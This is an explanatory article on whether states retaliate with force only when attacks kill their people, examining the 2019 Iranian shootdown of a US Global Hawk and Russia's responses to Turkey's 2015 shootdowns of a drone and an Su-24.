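# Casualty thresholds in retaliation decisions after attacks on unmanned and technical assets

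## What is a casualty threshold?

A casualty threshold is the idea that a state answers an attack with force if the attack kills its own people, and with something milder if it doesn't. A missile that may kill everyone aboard a crewed aircraft destroys only a machine when it hits a drone. The journalist Kelsey Atherton wrote in Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* that avenging a human death is a very different reason to start a war from avenging lost equipment. Donald Trump reasoned similarly in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, when he remarked that "we had nobody in the drone".

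The casualty threshold matters in practice because states now have much important equipment with few or no people nearby. More than 80 countries fly military drones. Most satellites have no crew, and a data centre or a centrifuge hall (where spinning machines enrich uranium) can stand nearly empty at night. If the threshold holds, an attacker who takes care to kill nobody can destroy any of these with little risk of being bombed in return. But an attacker who wrongly relies on it may start an unintended war.

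A non-fatal attack is one that kills nobody on the side attacked, whatever it destroys. Inhabited assets are platforms or sites with people aboard or inside, and uninhabited assets are those without. Retaliation is any harmful act in reply to an attack, from sanctions and cyber operations to air strikes. It is kinetic when it uses physical force, such as missiles or bombs. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or geographical scope of a conflict. A state can therefore retaliate without escalating much by doing roughly as much harm as it suffered.

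### A line both sides can recognise

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) asked how enemies who cannot negotiate keep a war limited. He started with small puzzles. In one, two commanders with the same map must each draw a line for their troops to occupy, without talking to each other. The troops will clash if the lines overlap or leave a gap. Most people who tried the puzzle drew their line along a river on the map, while the fifteen who ignored the river drew fourteen different lines.

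The river works because it differs in kind from everything around it. Nothing distinguishes a line one mile beyond it from a line two miles beyond. Schelling thought limits in real wars arise in the same way, and his main example was poison gas, which the belligerents of the Second World War did not use. A limit of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" needed no explanation. In Korea, the corresponding limit separated atomic weapons from all others. On this view, war takes place in a "lumpy, discrete world", where each side notices differences in kind far more readily than differences in degree. Such limits hold partly because both sides fear that, if one is broken, they may not find another in time to stop the war from spreading.

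Schelling's examples here are weapons, places and kinds of aid rather than death counts, but deaths seem to fit the same pattern. The break between no deaths and some deaths is like the one between no gas and some gas, and there is no comparable break between three deaths and five. His closest example is American aid to the French in Indochina, which Washington limited to "material, not people". If Washington had sent a few ground troops, it would have had no convincing way to show how many more might follow.

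The comparison with gas is imperfect, though, because a commander decides whether to use gas, while whether anyone dies in an attack depends partly on luck. A raid on an empty building may kill an unexpected guard, and the crew of a stricken aircraft may parachute to safety. An attacker that resolves to cause no deaths therefore can't be sure of succeeding, as it could if it resolved to use no gas.

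The two sides may also disagree about where the threshold lies. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Army, defines escalation as a rise in intensity or scope that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. One side may believe that the conflict has changed character while the other, knowing the same facts, believes that little has happened. The study uses the term inadvertent escalation for cases in which a state acts deliberately but does not know that its opponent regards the act as a grave step. A casualty threshold therefore protects an attacker only if the attacked government holds to it, however confident the attacker is that it has stayed below the threshold.

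Richard Smoke, an early scholar of escalation, called a noticeable line of this sort a saliency. In his 1977 book *War: Controlling Escalation*, he defined escalation as an action that "crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war", taken when the actor cannot know everything that will follow from it. *Wargame of Drones*, by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), draws on Smoke's book for its "saliency criterion", the threshold that separates acts that warrant an escalatory reply from acts that do not. Lin-Greenberg suggests that attacks on drones may not meet this criterion. A casualty threshold is, in effect, one proposal about what the criterion consists of, though it stretches Smoke's definition slightly. Smoke was describing the limits of a war already under way, whereas many drone losses happen in a crisis or something close to peace, before anyone has worked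 out limits.

### Who was there, and who died

Describing losses as "manned" or "unmanned" blurs three situations that need to be treated separately: nobody was aboard or inside the building, people were there but survived, or people died.

Lin-Greenberg ran a set of wargames in which some teams of officers lost a drone and others lost an aircraft whose four crew members all died. The two groups responded differently, which could be because of the deaths or because the enemy had fired on people. If the second explanation is right, teams would have responded in much the same way had the crew parachuted to safety. Only a wargame in which the crew survived could distinguish the two explanations. If firing on people is what matters, the threshold depends on whether the asset has people aboard, and "casualty threshold" is the wrong name for it.

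Survivors can also be captured. According to a history of Cold War drone operations quoted by Lin-Greenberg, the name plate of a captured drone never attracts the attention that an American pilot in prison does. A prisoner is a continuing public problem for the attacked government and may put more pressure on it than a death would. The distinction between inhabited and uninhabited targets is even looser for buildings. An aircraft is designed either with or without room for people, but a data centre that is inhabited at noon may be uninhabited after a warning and an evacuation.

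Leaders weigh both the deaths their own state has suffered and the deaths their planned reply would probably cause. After a non-fatal attack, a president may hold back because no citizen died, or because the only available strike would kill many people on the other side. Judgments of proportionality often combine the two considerations. In politics, a proportionate reply is one that matches the harm done, so almost any lethal reply looks disproportionate when an attack has killed nobody. (In the law of self-defence, proportionality means limiting force to what defence requires.)

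Deaths suffered and deaths expected can lead to different predictions. Suppose the attacked state could hit an unstaffed radar station and kill no one. It would be expected to strike if expected deaths were the only obstacle, but to hold back if it was restrained by having suffered no deaths itself. There is also a strategic reason to count the other side's dead. RAND's study includes a framework of questions for judging whether an American action would provoke a rival, and one of them is whether the action would cause casualties that stir up political feeling and a desire to escalate. The state that receives the reply may have its own casualty threshold, and the deaths the reply causes would count toward it.

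### The scale of replies

Governments can retaliate in many ways, so "answers with force" needs a fixed meaning. The scale below runs from the mildest response to the most severe.

| Reply | What the attacked state does | Force? |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Ignores, hides or plays down the loss | No |
| Protest | Complains to the attacker, or condemns it in public or at the United Nations | No |
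| Sanctions | Restricts the attacker's trade, finance or travel | No |
| Cyber operation | Disrupts or damages the attacker's computer systems | No |
| Show of force | Moves ships, aircraft or troops where the attacker will notice them, without firing | No |
| Limited strike | Hits a few chosen targets with missiles, bombs or shells, and stops | Yes |
| Wider war | Attacks repeatedly, or over a larger area | Yes |

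Lin-Greenberg ranks kinetic strikes above a show of force and a show of force above a diplomatic rebuke. The ends of this scale are hardly controversial, but the order in the middle is more doubtful. A cyber operation that shuts down a port does more harm than a bomber flying past the coast, but ranks lower. This matters less for testing a casualty threshold, because the relevant boundary is between a show of force and a limited strike.

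Mazarr and colleagues criticize scales of this kind more broadly. The "ladder of escalation", which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made famous in 1965 with a 44-rung version, assumes that both sides see the same rungs, put them in the same order and know which one they are on. It also makes escalation look easy to control, since people usually climb a ladder deliberately. The seven steps here sort replies by intensity after the event. They do not describe how the other side will take a reply, and they do not account for geography, so a strike on the attacker's allies in a third country would need a separate note.

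### Other reasons for holding back

When a state loses a drone and does nothing, the fact that no one was aboard is one possible explanation, but six others are worth checking in every case.

One confounding factor is the value of the asset, because crewed aircraft tend to cost more than uncrewed ones. According to US Air Force figures cited by Lin-Greenberg, an MC-12 reconnaissance aircraft costs about $17 million, while a Predator drone with similar abilities costs a little over $4 million. A government that tolerates the loss of a Predator may therefore be responding to its lower price rather than the absence of a crew. The Navy drone that Iran destroyed in 2019 cost $130 million, so it is a better test of whether casualties matter. Each loss also matters more to a state with a small fleet, and some uncrewed assets do work that nothing else can do. Mazarr and colleagues note that Russian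 military doctrine treats damage to most of Russia's space-based assets as highly escalatory, though a strike on a satellite would normally kill nobody.

Location also matters, because a state has a stronger grievance when its own territory is attacked than when it loses a drone that strayed over a border. States usually lose drones abroad or over disputed water, while centrifuge halls and many data centres are on home territory. Mild responses to drone losses may therefore be partly due to where the drones were lost, which makes it hard to apply lessons from aircraft to buildings.

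Uncertainty about who is to blame also favours delay, whether or not anyone has died. An attacked government may not know at the time whether anyone in the enemy capital ordered an attack or, after sabotage or a cyber operation, which country carried it out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow.

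The same episode shows why repetition matters. John F. Kennedy did not bomb the missile site that had fired, but he told his advisers that the United States should destroy such sites from the air if more planes came under fire. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could also lead to harsher retaliation, particularly once the losses begin to hamper military operations. A state's decision not to retaliate for one shootdown is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to repeated ones.

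A state may also hold back because the attacker is strong, which can look like a casualty threshold. According to the RAND study, a state has reason to escalate when doing so improves its prospects and the added harm does not outweigh the gain. Against a nuclear power, or a neighbour with many missiles in range, the harm may be too great however many people the original attack killed.

Finally, a government can sometimes hide the loss. It may be able to disown a drone when it could not disown dead or captured airmen, and if the public never hears of the attack, there is no public pressure to retaliate. Losses that both governments kept quiet are missing from lists of cases, and most of them presumably drew no forceful response, so public cases probably understate how often states don't retaliate for non-fatal attacks.

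These six are not the only possibilities. Only one of the fifteen questions in the RAND framework concerns casualties. Others cover whether a crisis is already under way, whether leaders' credibility is at stake, whether the act goes well beyond tit for tat, and whether it threatens command posts or nuclear forces. The answer to any of these could be yes even if the attack kills nobody. The framework's creators intend it as an aid to discussion and do not claim that it predicts outcomes, but it is a fair indication of how many factors besides casualties are involved.

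Mild responses to attacks on drones could also be a selection effect, if governments sent drones only on missions where little was at stake. Lin-Greenberg answers that China flies drones over contested parts of the East and South China Seas and that the United States has sent them to the Baltics and Central Europe, where the stakes are significant. These examples show that drones are not reserved for low-stakes missions, but drone missions could still be somewhat less sensitive on average than crewed ones.

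### Two versions of the claim

Taken literally, a casualty threshold means that a state uses force when deaths are above it and does not when they are below it. But deaths do not guarantee a strike. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States responded with a massive mobilisation, which is a show of force on the scale above. The remaining claim, about non-fatal attacks, has a strong and a weak version.

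The strong version is that deaths are necessary for a forceful reply. If F is a limited strike or worse, D is deaths on the attacked side, and X is everything else about the case, including the six factors above, then the strong version is P(F | not D, X) = 0 for every X. In other words, if nobody on the attacked side has died, the probability of a forceful reply is zero whatever the other circumstances. One clear case of a state bombing another over a non-fatal attack is enough to refute this claim. Restraint after deaths, as in 1969, is consistent with it.

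The weak version is that deaths make a forceful reply more likely: P(F | D, X) > P(F | not D, X). X has to be the same on both sides. Real cases rarely meet this condition, so researchers use wargames and surveys in which they can vary the deaths and hold everything else constant. No single case can refute the weak version. It can also be true without being very useful. If deaths raised the chance of a strike from 50 per cent to 55 (invented figures), the weak version would be true, but an attacker who chose an empty building in the hope of avoiding a strike would still face an even chance of one.

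## Why did the United States not strike Iran in June 2019?

June 2019 almost produced a counterexample to the strong version of the casualty threshold. Iran shot down an American drone, killing no one, and the United States came within half an hour, perhaps within ten minutes, of bombing Iran before Trump stopped the strike. The next morning he wrote on Twitter that a general expected 150 people to die, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

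Leaders rarely explain so plainly why they called off an attack. But Trump gave this explanation afterward, and reporters and two of his officials have described the day differently.

### The drone and the plane beside it

Early on 20 June, Iranian time, a surface-to-air missile hit a US Navy RQ-4A Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, said it had fired the missile. Estimates of the drone's price include $130 million (Washington Examiner, *Trump reportedly cancels attack on Iran*), $146 million (Responsible Statecraft, 2020) and $200 million (Iran Times, 2022). Relations were already bad. Trump had left the nuclear agreement with Iran the year before and tightened sanctions, and a week before the shootdown, explosions had damaged two tankers in the Gulf of Oman. Washington blamed Iran, which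 denied responsibility.

The two governments disagreed about where the drone was. Lieutenant General Joseph Guastella, who commanded US air forces in the region, said it was 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast, according to the NPR report in KETR's *Trump Says He Called Off Strike On Iran*. A state's airspace extends 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) out to sea, so by his figure the drone was outside Iranian airspace. Iran's foreign minister said the drone had violated it. According to GBH's *US prepped for strikes on Iran before approval was withdrawn* (2019), Iranian officers also said that nobody had answered their radio warnings and that they had collected debris from Iranian waters. Iran displayed the debris but released no pictures of its recovery. The War Zone's *Here's Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) concludes that the American imagery gave more weight to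 the US position.

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' aerospace force, then said that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone. He said his forces could have shot it down but held back because they only meant to give a warning. The US military confirmed that a P-8 was nearby, but said it had stayed in international airspace and could not hold 35 people. Trump accepted the story and raised the number to 38. The Hill's *Trump* reported that he told reporters on Saturday that Iran had been "very wise" to spare the plane.

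If Hajizadeh was telling the truth, the Guards were relying on a casualty threshold when they picked their target. Trump thought they were. In his NBC interview on Friday, he said the Iranians had probably known the aircraft was unmanned and had understood that he would hit them very hard if it had carried a person. But Hajizadeh spoke only after the shootdown and had an obvious interest in making a risky act look careful. The Guards may have expected an unmanned target to protect them from bombing, but the United States nearly bombed Iran anyway.

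### Thursday in Washington

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, argued hardest for a strike. According to Responsible Statecraft's account of Bolton's memoir, Trump, Bolton and other officials first agreed at a breakfast meeting to strike, and Bolton ended a later discussion by restating the "breakfast package" as the decision. The plan covered three sites, which the New York Times identified as radar and missile batteries, according to *Trump Says He Aborted Retaliatory Strike to Spare Iranian Lives*, a Reuters report in The Algemeiner. Planners set the attack for just before dawn on Friday in Iran to reduce the risk to Iranians, an official told the New York Times, whose report the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Trump approves strikes on Iran but delays carrying out attack*.

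One of the three sites may not have housed the weapon that hit the drone. The War Zone cites a Newsweek report that the Pentagon planned to strike an S-125, a Russian-made missile system, because it believed that system had shot down the drone. Iran said it had used a road-mobile system of its own.

Around midday, Trump took questions from the press alongside the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. He said that Iran had made a very big mistake and that reporters would "find out" how he meant to respond. He also said it made a "big, big difference" that nobody was aboard the drone. He said this hours before he cancelled the strike, so he can't have invented the point afterwards to excuse a change of mind. Even so, he let the preparations continue.

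Congressional leaders came to the White House in the afternoon. Chuck Schumer, the senior Democrat in the Senate, told Trump that he could "bumble" into a war he did not intend, according to the Associated Press report *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019). At 7 p.m. military and diplomatic officials still expected the strike to go ahead. Trump met his advisers again in the Oval Office that evening, asked how many people would die, and called off the strike.

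### Conflicting accounts of the last half hour

The accounts differ first on how far the operation had gone. Senior officials told the New York Times that Trump had approved the strikes, and that planes were in the air and ships in position when the order to stand down arrived. Trump denied this in *Interview with Chuck Todd of NBC News* (The American Presidency Project, 2019). He said that officers asked him for a decision about half an hour before the planned strike, that no planes had taken off, and that he never gave a final order. That morning he had tweeted that he stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand. The tweets also said the shootdown happened on Monday, when it happened on Thursday, so his exact figures are not very reliable.

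These versions differ less than they seem to. Aircraft can take off and wait for a final order, and a president who approved a plan in the morning may still see the evening's order as the real decision. American ships in the region carried cruise missiles, so a strike could have begun without any aircraft crossing into Iran. In every version, the preparations were real and almost complete.

It is less clear when Trump learned that 150 people might die. He told NBC that he asked at the last moment, that the general had to go and find out, and that the answer made him stop the strike. Several reporters immediately doubted this account. Shear, Cooper and Schmitt wrote in the New York Times article *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was 'Not Proportionate'* that presidents and their officials typically discuss such figures early in their deliberations. NPR's Ron Elving also thought Trump's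 timing unlikely, according to MPR News' *Bolton defends Trump's canceled Iran strike* (2019).

The Washington Post's *'I Stopped It'* (Olorunnipa, Dawsey and colleagues, 2019) reports a more specific problem. Officials said Trump had received a detailed briefing earlier on Thursday, including a Pentagon estimate of up to 150 Iranian casualties. That evening he asked about the risks a second time, while Bolton argued strenuously for going ahead. Mark Esper, whom Trump had asked two days before the shootdown to become defence secretary, gives a similar account in his memoir. According to the Iran Times's summary, the Pentagon offered several options and pointed out which would probably cause Iranian casualties.

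The Post's account is the most plausible because it explains both why the figure existed early and why Trump remembers asking for it late. If it is right, the estimate did not change during the day. Either Trump paid little attention to it in the morning and more in the evening, when the strike was minutes away, or he had begun to doubt the strike for other reasons and the estimate gave him a good reason to call it off. The published accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

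It is also unclear whom the figure of 150 included. Trump spoke of 150 dead, while the officials cited by the Post spoke of up to 150 casualties, a word that in military use normally includes the wounded. The War Zone could not establish whether the people at risk were soldiers, civilians or both, though it saw no sign that the targets were civilian. Officials feared hundreds of civilian casualties, according to the ABC News report *Trump says he stopped Iran strike with just 10 minutes to spare* (Margolin, Santucci and Faulders, 2019). That is hard to reconcile with a pre-dawn attack on three air-defence sites, unless the officials were thinking of the fighting that might follow.

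### Two counts of the dead

Trump considered both that no Americans had died and that a strike might kill about 150 Iranians. Neither is enough to explain his decision not to strike.

Trump knew all day that no American had died, and the strike still nearly went ahead, so the absence of American deaths did not by itself hold him back. The estimate of 150 Iranian deaths would probably not have been decisive alone either. Trump said that he would have hit Iran very hard if the aircraft had carried a person, and he must have expected such a strike to kill people. He objected to the disproportion between the expected Iranian deaths and the lack of American ones. When reporters raised the estimate on Saturday, he answered that "anything is a lot" when the other side has shot down an unmanned aircraft, The Hill reported. Taken literally, that would rule out a strike expected to kill 15 people as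 well as one expected to kill 150.

Bolton's memoir is useful here because he thought the decision was wrong. The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, a hostile review, quotes his account of what Trump said in private: "Too many body bags", and, more than once, "Not proportionate". Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, tried to argue with him and failed. Bolton calls it the most irrational thing he ever saw a president do, and a turning point in his own thoughts about resigning. He had no motive to make Trump look humane, and yet the private reason he reports is the same as the public one. (By Sunday, three days after the cancellation, Bolton was defending it in public, warning against mistaking prudence for weakness.)

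Esper writes that Trump at first fixated on the price of the drone and wanted to destroy something worth more, "like an accountant keeping the books". Trump chose the option likely to do the most damage and cause the most casualties. A few hours later he was considering how many people the strike would kill. These two measures conflict when an attack destroys an expensive machine but kills nobody. The loss of a $130 million drone can justify destroying a good deal of Iranian equipment if the measure is money, but no Iranian deaths if the measure is lives. A leader's decision may therefore depend on which loss someone has drawn to his attention, and an attacker cannot control that.

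Esper's account also gives some evidence on whether expected deaths were the only obstacle. If they were, Trump could have switched to one of the less violent options on the Pentagon's list. Instead, he dropped the idea of a military reply altogether, which left Esper aghast. This suggests that Trump was less willing to strike at all because the United States had lost no one, though it may only show how hurried the decision was. According to Esper, Trump cancelled without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department, so perhaps nobody reminded him of the milder options. Those options may also have carried some expected deaths.

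Esper describes the killing of an American contractor in Iraq in December 2019 as crossing a red line that required the United States to respond. That attack differed from the June shootdown in other ways too, so it does not establish whether the United States would have struck Iran in June if the aircraft had carried an American crew.

### The reply without bombs

The United States retaliated with sanctions. Trump claimed on Friday morning that he had added some the night before, which his government did not immediately confirm. On Monday 24 June he signed an order for what he called "hard-hitting" sanctions on Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, among others, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2019). The US also asked the United Nations Security Council for a closed meeting, and Iran lodged a complaint with the Council, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes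 over potential death toll* (2019).

The Washington Post and the Associated Press reported that weekend that US Cyber Command had attacked Iranian military computers on the Thursday, disabling systems that controlled rocket and missile launchers. Iran's telecommunications minister replied that no American cyberattack had succeeded, and neither side published conclusive evidence of the damage. Bolton had helped clear the way for such operations. According to CyberScoop, his memoir describes how he overcame doubts in the intelligence agencies about a new directive on offensive cyber operations, which Trump signed in August 2018.

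If the reports of the cyberattack are accurate, Esper exaggerates when he writes that Trump abandoned retaliation entirely. Trump cancelled the strike, which would have killed people, but went ahead with sanctions and the cyberattack, both of which fall below the use of force on the scale of replies used here. The cyberattack is imperfect evidence of how the US responds to the loss of a drone, because officials said that planners had been preparing it for weeks, since before the shootdown. It was probably partly a response to Iran's alleged attacks on the tankers.

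Trump did not promise that the next drone would be treated as leniently. "If they do something else, it'll be double," he told NBC.

### Other explanations

Trump may not have wanted a war. He had long opposed new American wars in the Middle East, and in the NBC interview he complained that the country had spent $7 trillion there. Esper describes Trump as repeatedly eager to attack Iran until someone explained what an attack would require. After missiles and drones hit a Saudi oil complex that September, Trump again preferred the harshest option, but backed off when Esper and General Mark Milley described the troop deployment it would need. Given this pattern, he might have cancelled the June strike regardless of the casualty estimate.

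This explanation overlaps with the casualty one, since a strike looked like the start of a war partly because it would kill Iranians. The War Zone argued that Iran would very likely respond to such deaths in kind, and a senior official briefed on the plan told ABC News that the attack would have escalated the situation quickly. Trump could have objected to the estimate of 150 deaths out of concern for the people, fear of what Iran would do next, or both. His reluctance was not a fixed trait, since he approved a war against Iran in 2026, as The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) describes.

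He may also have believed that the shootdown was a mistake. On Thursday he said he found it "hard to believe it was intentional" and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had fired. He had just come from a briefing on the incident, and Lemire and colleagues thought he was passing on what he had heard there. Unconfirmed reports also described intelligence that some Iranian leaders were furious with the Guards for firing. A government has less reason to punish a state for a local commander's error than for a decision made by the state's leaders.

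By Saturday, Trump no longer thought the shootdown was a mistake and was calling it "probably intentional", in the transcript published as Iran Watch's *Remarks by President Trump Before Marine One Departure (Excerpts)* (2019). He added that, regardless, Iran had targeted something without a person in it, "so we want to be proportionate". He could therefore drop the theory of a mistake and still defend his decision not to strike. But the theory may have contributed to that decision on Thursday evening, when he apparently still believed it.

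Trump also heard arguments against war from outside the government. The Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson had argued on air that week against war with Iran, and a White House official told the Associated Press that he was making a similar case to Trump in private. Trump was also growing frustrated with Bolton's advocacy of a strike. A senior official insisted to NPR that the president's advisers and the Pentagon's leaders had been in "complete unanimity" about the right response. If that is true, the outside advice matters more, because few people inside the government were telling him to stop. But Carlson opposed war with Iran in general, and his argument would have applied equally if Iran had shot down a crewed plane. The reasons Trump himself gave, in public and in private, were that the drone was unmanned and that a strike would kill people.

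Trump's confidence in sanctions made it easier to wait. He told NBC that Iran's economy was "shattered" and that he thought its leaders wanted to negotiate. Iranian officials told Reuters that he had sent them a message through Oman, warning of an imminent attack but offering talks. Trump and a spokesman for Iran's Supreme National Security Council both denied that he had sent it. Whether or not he did, he had little to lose by holding off that night if he thought time was on his side. This may explain why he was willing to hold back, but the same sanctions were in place when he approved the strikes that morning.

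That last objection applies to nearly all the explanations, including the simple one that no American had died, because each was already true that morning. Democratic leaders urged caution in the afternoon, and if the unconfirmed reports of anger in Tehran are right, new intelligence may have swayed Trump. But the best-attested change just before the cancellation is that he asked again how many Iranians would die. It is therefore reasonable to think that the estimate of 150 deaths played a large part in the cancellation, and that it looked so large to him because the drone carried no one. The evidence does not support a stronger claim, for instance that Trump would never have bombed Iran over a drone.

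### What the law allowed

Trump's word "proportionate" is also a legal term with a different meaning. In law, proportionality applies only once a state has a right to use force, and it was not obvious that the loss of one drone gave the United States that right.

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but doesn't define an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force qualify, judged by their "scale and effects", and that a mere frontier incident does not. A state that suffers a lesser use of force can protest, impose sanctions or take other peaceful countermeasures, but it can't lawfully respond with a missile strike.

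By that standard, a single shootdown with no deaths is a doubtful armed attack. The court considered a closer case in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. Iran had sued over American attacks on its oil installations in the 1980s, some of them carried out after a mine damaged a US frigate but killed nobody. The court did not rule out that mining a single warship could trigger the right of self-defence, so an attack may qualify as an armed attack even if nobody dies. But it found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine inconclusive, and it considered the American reply disproportionate anyway, noting that the ship was "severely damaged but not sunk, and without loss of life". The lack of deaths counted against the size of the reply but did not settle whether there had been an armed attack.

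A mine that holes a frigate could easily kill sailors, but nobody could have died aboard the Global Hawk, so it is uncertain whether the court would extend its remark about a single warship to a single drone. The drone's position is also disputed. If it had entered Iranian airspace, Iran could argue that it was lawfully defending its territory against a foreign military aircraft, and the United States would have had no armed attack to answer.

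The United States does not accept the court's distinction between grave and lesser uses of force. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2015) sets out the long-held American position that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position in 2004 after the *Oil Platforms* judgment, arguing that if only grave attacks justified self-defence, states would have an incentive to launch a series of small ones in the hope of avoiding a defensive reply. The same objection can be made to a political casualty threshold. However, a low legal bar could also let a minor incident escalate into a war. The United States listed the June shootdown as an "armed attack" in its January 2020 letter to the Security Council justifying the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. On the American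 view of the law, Trump could therefore have struck Iran as long as the strike was necessary and proportionate.

Lawyers judge a reply by what defence requires, not by whether it kills as many people as the attack did. If Iran's missile crews had been preparing to fire on more American aircraft, destroying their batteries might have been proportionate even if 150 soldiers died. Attacking an empty oil terminal to punish Iran could have been unlawful even though it would have killed no one, because punishment is not defence. The planned strike would have faced a similar difficulty because it was due about a day after the shootdown, when the missile had already done its damage. The United States would have had to show that further attacks were likely. Striking a target that had not fired the missile would have been even harder to justify.

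The law of armed conflict has a second rule of proportionality, which applies to each attack regardless of who started the fighting. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Soldiers at a missile site aren't civilians, so the rule would have restricted a strike expected to kill 150 villagers far more than one expected to kill 150 air-defence troops. Trump didn't make this distinction when he explained his decision. He compared the total number of Iranians who might die with the fact that no Americans had died.

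## Why did Russia not strike Turkey in 2015?

On 24 November 2015, a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. Russia lost two men as well as the aircraft. Both crewmen ejected, but Syrian rebels shot the pilot, Oleg Peshkov, as he came down by parachute, and a marine, Alexander Pozynich, died in the attempt to rescue the crew. The navigator, Konstantin Murakhtin, survived. Casagrande (2015) recorded both deaths within the week in *Russian Airstrikes in Syria*.

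Russia did not strike Turkey after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian aircraft, although two people died in the incident. Trump could say in June 2019 that Iran had killed no Americans, but Vladimir Putin had no such reason for restraint. The case doesn't refute the strong version of the casualty threshold, which concerns only attacks that kill nobody, but it shows that a deadly attack on a crewed aircraft does not always lead to a strike on the attacker's territory.

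Russia had been bombing Syrian rebels since 30 September to keep President Bashar al-Assad in power, while Turkey armed some of those rebels, including brigades of Syrian Turkmen, who have close ethnic ties to the Turks. Turkey said the Su-24 had spent 17 seconds in its airspace despite repeated warnings, and its NATO allies supported this account, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Crisis in Turkish-Russian Relations*. Russia insisted that the plane had never left Syria.

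### The drone in October

Thirty-nine days before Turkey shot down the Russian jet, its fighters had shot down a drone that crossed the same border and, according to the Turkish military, did not respond to three warnings. Lin-Greenberg opens *Wargame of Drones* by comparing the two shootdowns. He writes that Russia "publicly ignored" the loss of the drone and took no visible action, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys after losing the jet.

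Turkey shot down aircraft near its border with Syria twice in under six weeks, and only the second had people aboard. The two incidents look close to a natural experiment, except that Russia denied that the first aircraft, a drone, was Russian. On the day it was shot down, Colonel General Andrei Kartapolov of the General Staff told foreign military attachés that he had checked, and that every Russian drone was either on a mission or at its base, according to Interfax's *All Russian drones in Syria either at airbase or on mission* (2015). He suggested that they guess whose drone it was, or find out for themselves.

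Turkish prime minister Ahmet Davutoğlu said in an interview that Moscow had given Ankara the same answer "in a friendly manner", according to *Turkish PM Davutoglu says downed drone was Russian-made* (Pamuk and Butler, 2015). He thought Russia had built the drone, but that it could have belonged to Syrian government forces or a Kurdish militia.

Russia's denial may well have been false. The wreckage resembled an Orlan-10, a small Russian reconnaissance drone, according to the Washington Post's *Turkey downs drone near Syrian border; Russia denies aircraft lost*. The US military said "all indications" were that it was Russian (*Turkey shoots down drone*, The Peninsula, 2015). A Ukrainian battalion commander who knew Russian drones from the war in Ukraine agreed, though he had seen only photographs. Russia does not appear to have acknowledged the drone since.

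If the drone was Syrian or Kurdish, Russia had lost nothing, and its inaction in October was not restraint. If the drone was Russian, Moscow chose to disown it and could then hardly punish Turkey for destroying it. Lin-Greenberg expects governments to disavow drones more easily than crewed aircraft, so a false denial would fit his theory that drone losses call for milder replies. But Russia would then have been able to stay quiet partly because it could plausibly deny the loss. A government can't plausibly deny the destruction of a well-known building on its own soil.

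Even if the drone was Russian, it differed from the Su-24 in more than lacking a crew. The Orlan-10 takes off from a catapult and flies at up to about 93 miles per hour, according to Defense One's *Did NATO Forces Just Down a Russian Drone Over Turkey?* (2015). Losing one matters far less to an air force than losing a two-seat jet bomber. The drone also came down inside Turkey, where Turkish officials could examine it. The Su-24 crashed in Syria, and Russia said it had never left Syrian airspace, so Russia had an easier case to make about the jet.

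Relations between Russia and Turkey had also changed by the time Turkey shot down the jet. The day before Turkey shot down the drone, a Russian military delegation was in Ankara trying to ease tensions over earlier airspace violations, and Turkey's foreign minister said the Russians had apologised several times. A public quarrel over the drone would have undone that work. In the days before Turkey shot down the jet, Russian planes were bombing Turkmen villages near the border, over Turkish objections. Putin had also recently met Turkey's leaders in Antalya, where he believed he had offered them help on sensitive matters.

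Russia's harsher reply in November fits the weak version of the casualty threshold, in which deaths make a forceful reply more likely. But it can't show that the deaths caused the difference. It also can't separate the effect of deaths from the effect of having a crew aboard, because Peshkov survived the Turkish missile but died before he reached the ground.

### A reply with bombs, but not on Turkey

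Russia chose sanctions "instead of a direct military response", according to an analysis by the Moshe Dayan Center, a research institute in Tel Aviv. Russia did attack the people Turkey supported in Syria, but not Turkish territory or forces.

Russia first imposed sanctions by decree on 28 November. Gafarli's *Russia and Turkey* (2015) lists an end to visa-free travel, a ban on charter flights, and restrictions on Turkish imports, workers and building contractors. The authorities also jailed ten Turkish businessmen who had come to a trade fair. On 3 December, Russia's energy minister said talks on a large new gas pipeline to Turkey would stop.

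The Center for American Progress put the cost to Turkey at more than $8 billion for 2016, while economists cited by Gafarli expected the sanctions to add $5–10 billion to Turkey's current account deficit. That deficit, roughly the amount by which a country's payments abroad exceed its earnings from abroad, was then about $35 billion. Turkey was earning about $4 billion a year from Russian tourists and had exported $2.7 billion of goods to Russia in the first nine months of 2015. Over a full year, the two would come to a little under $8 billion, so the higher estimates must either include other losses, such as building contracts, or be too high.

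The Washington Post's *Putin threatens Turkey for shooting down Russian warplane* described the sanctions as targeting $30 billion in trade. That was roughly all the trade between the two countries, and about four-fifths of it was Russian exports, chiefly gas and petroleum products. Russia kept selling the gas but mostly stopped buying from Turkey, which hurt Turkey more than it hurt Russia.

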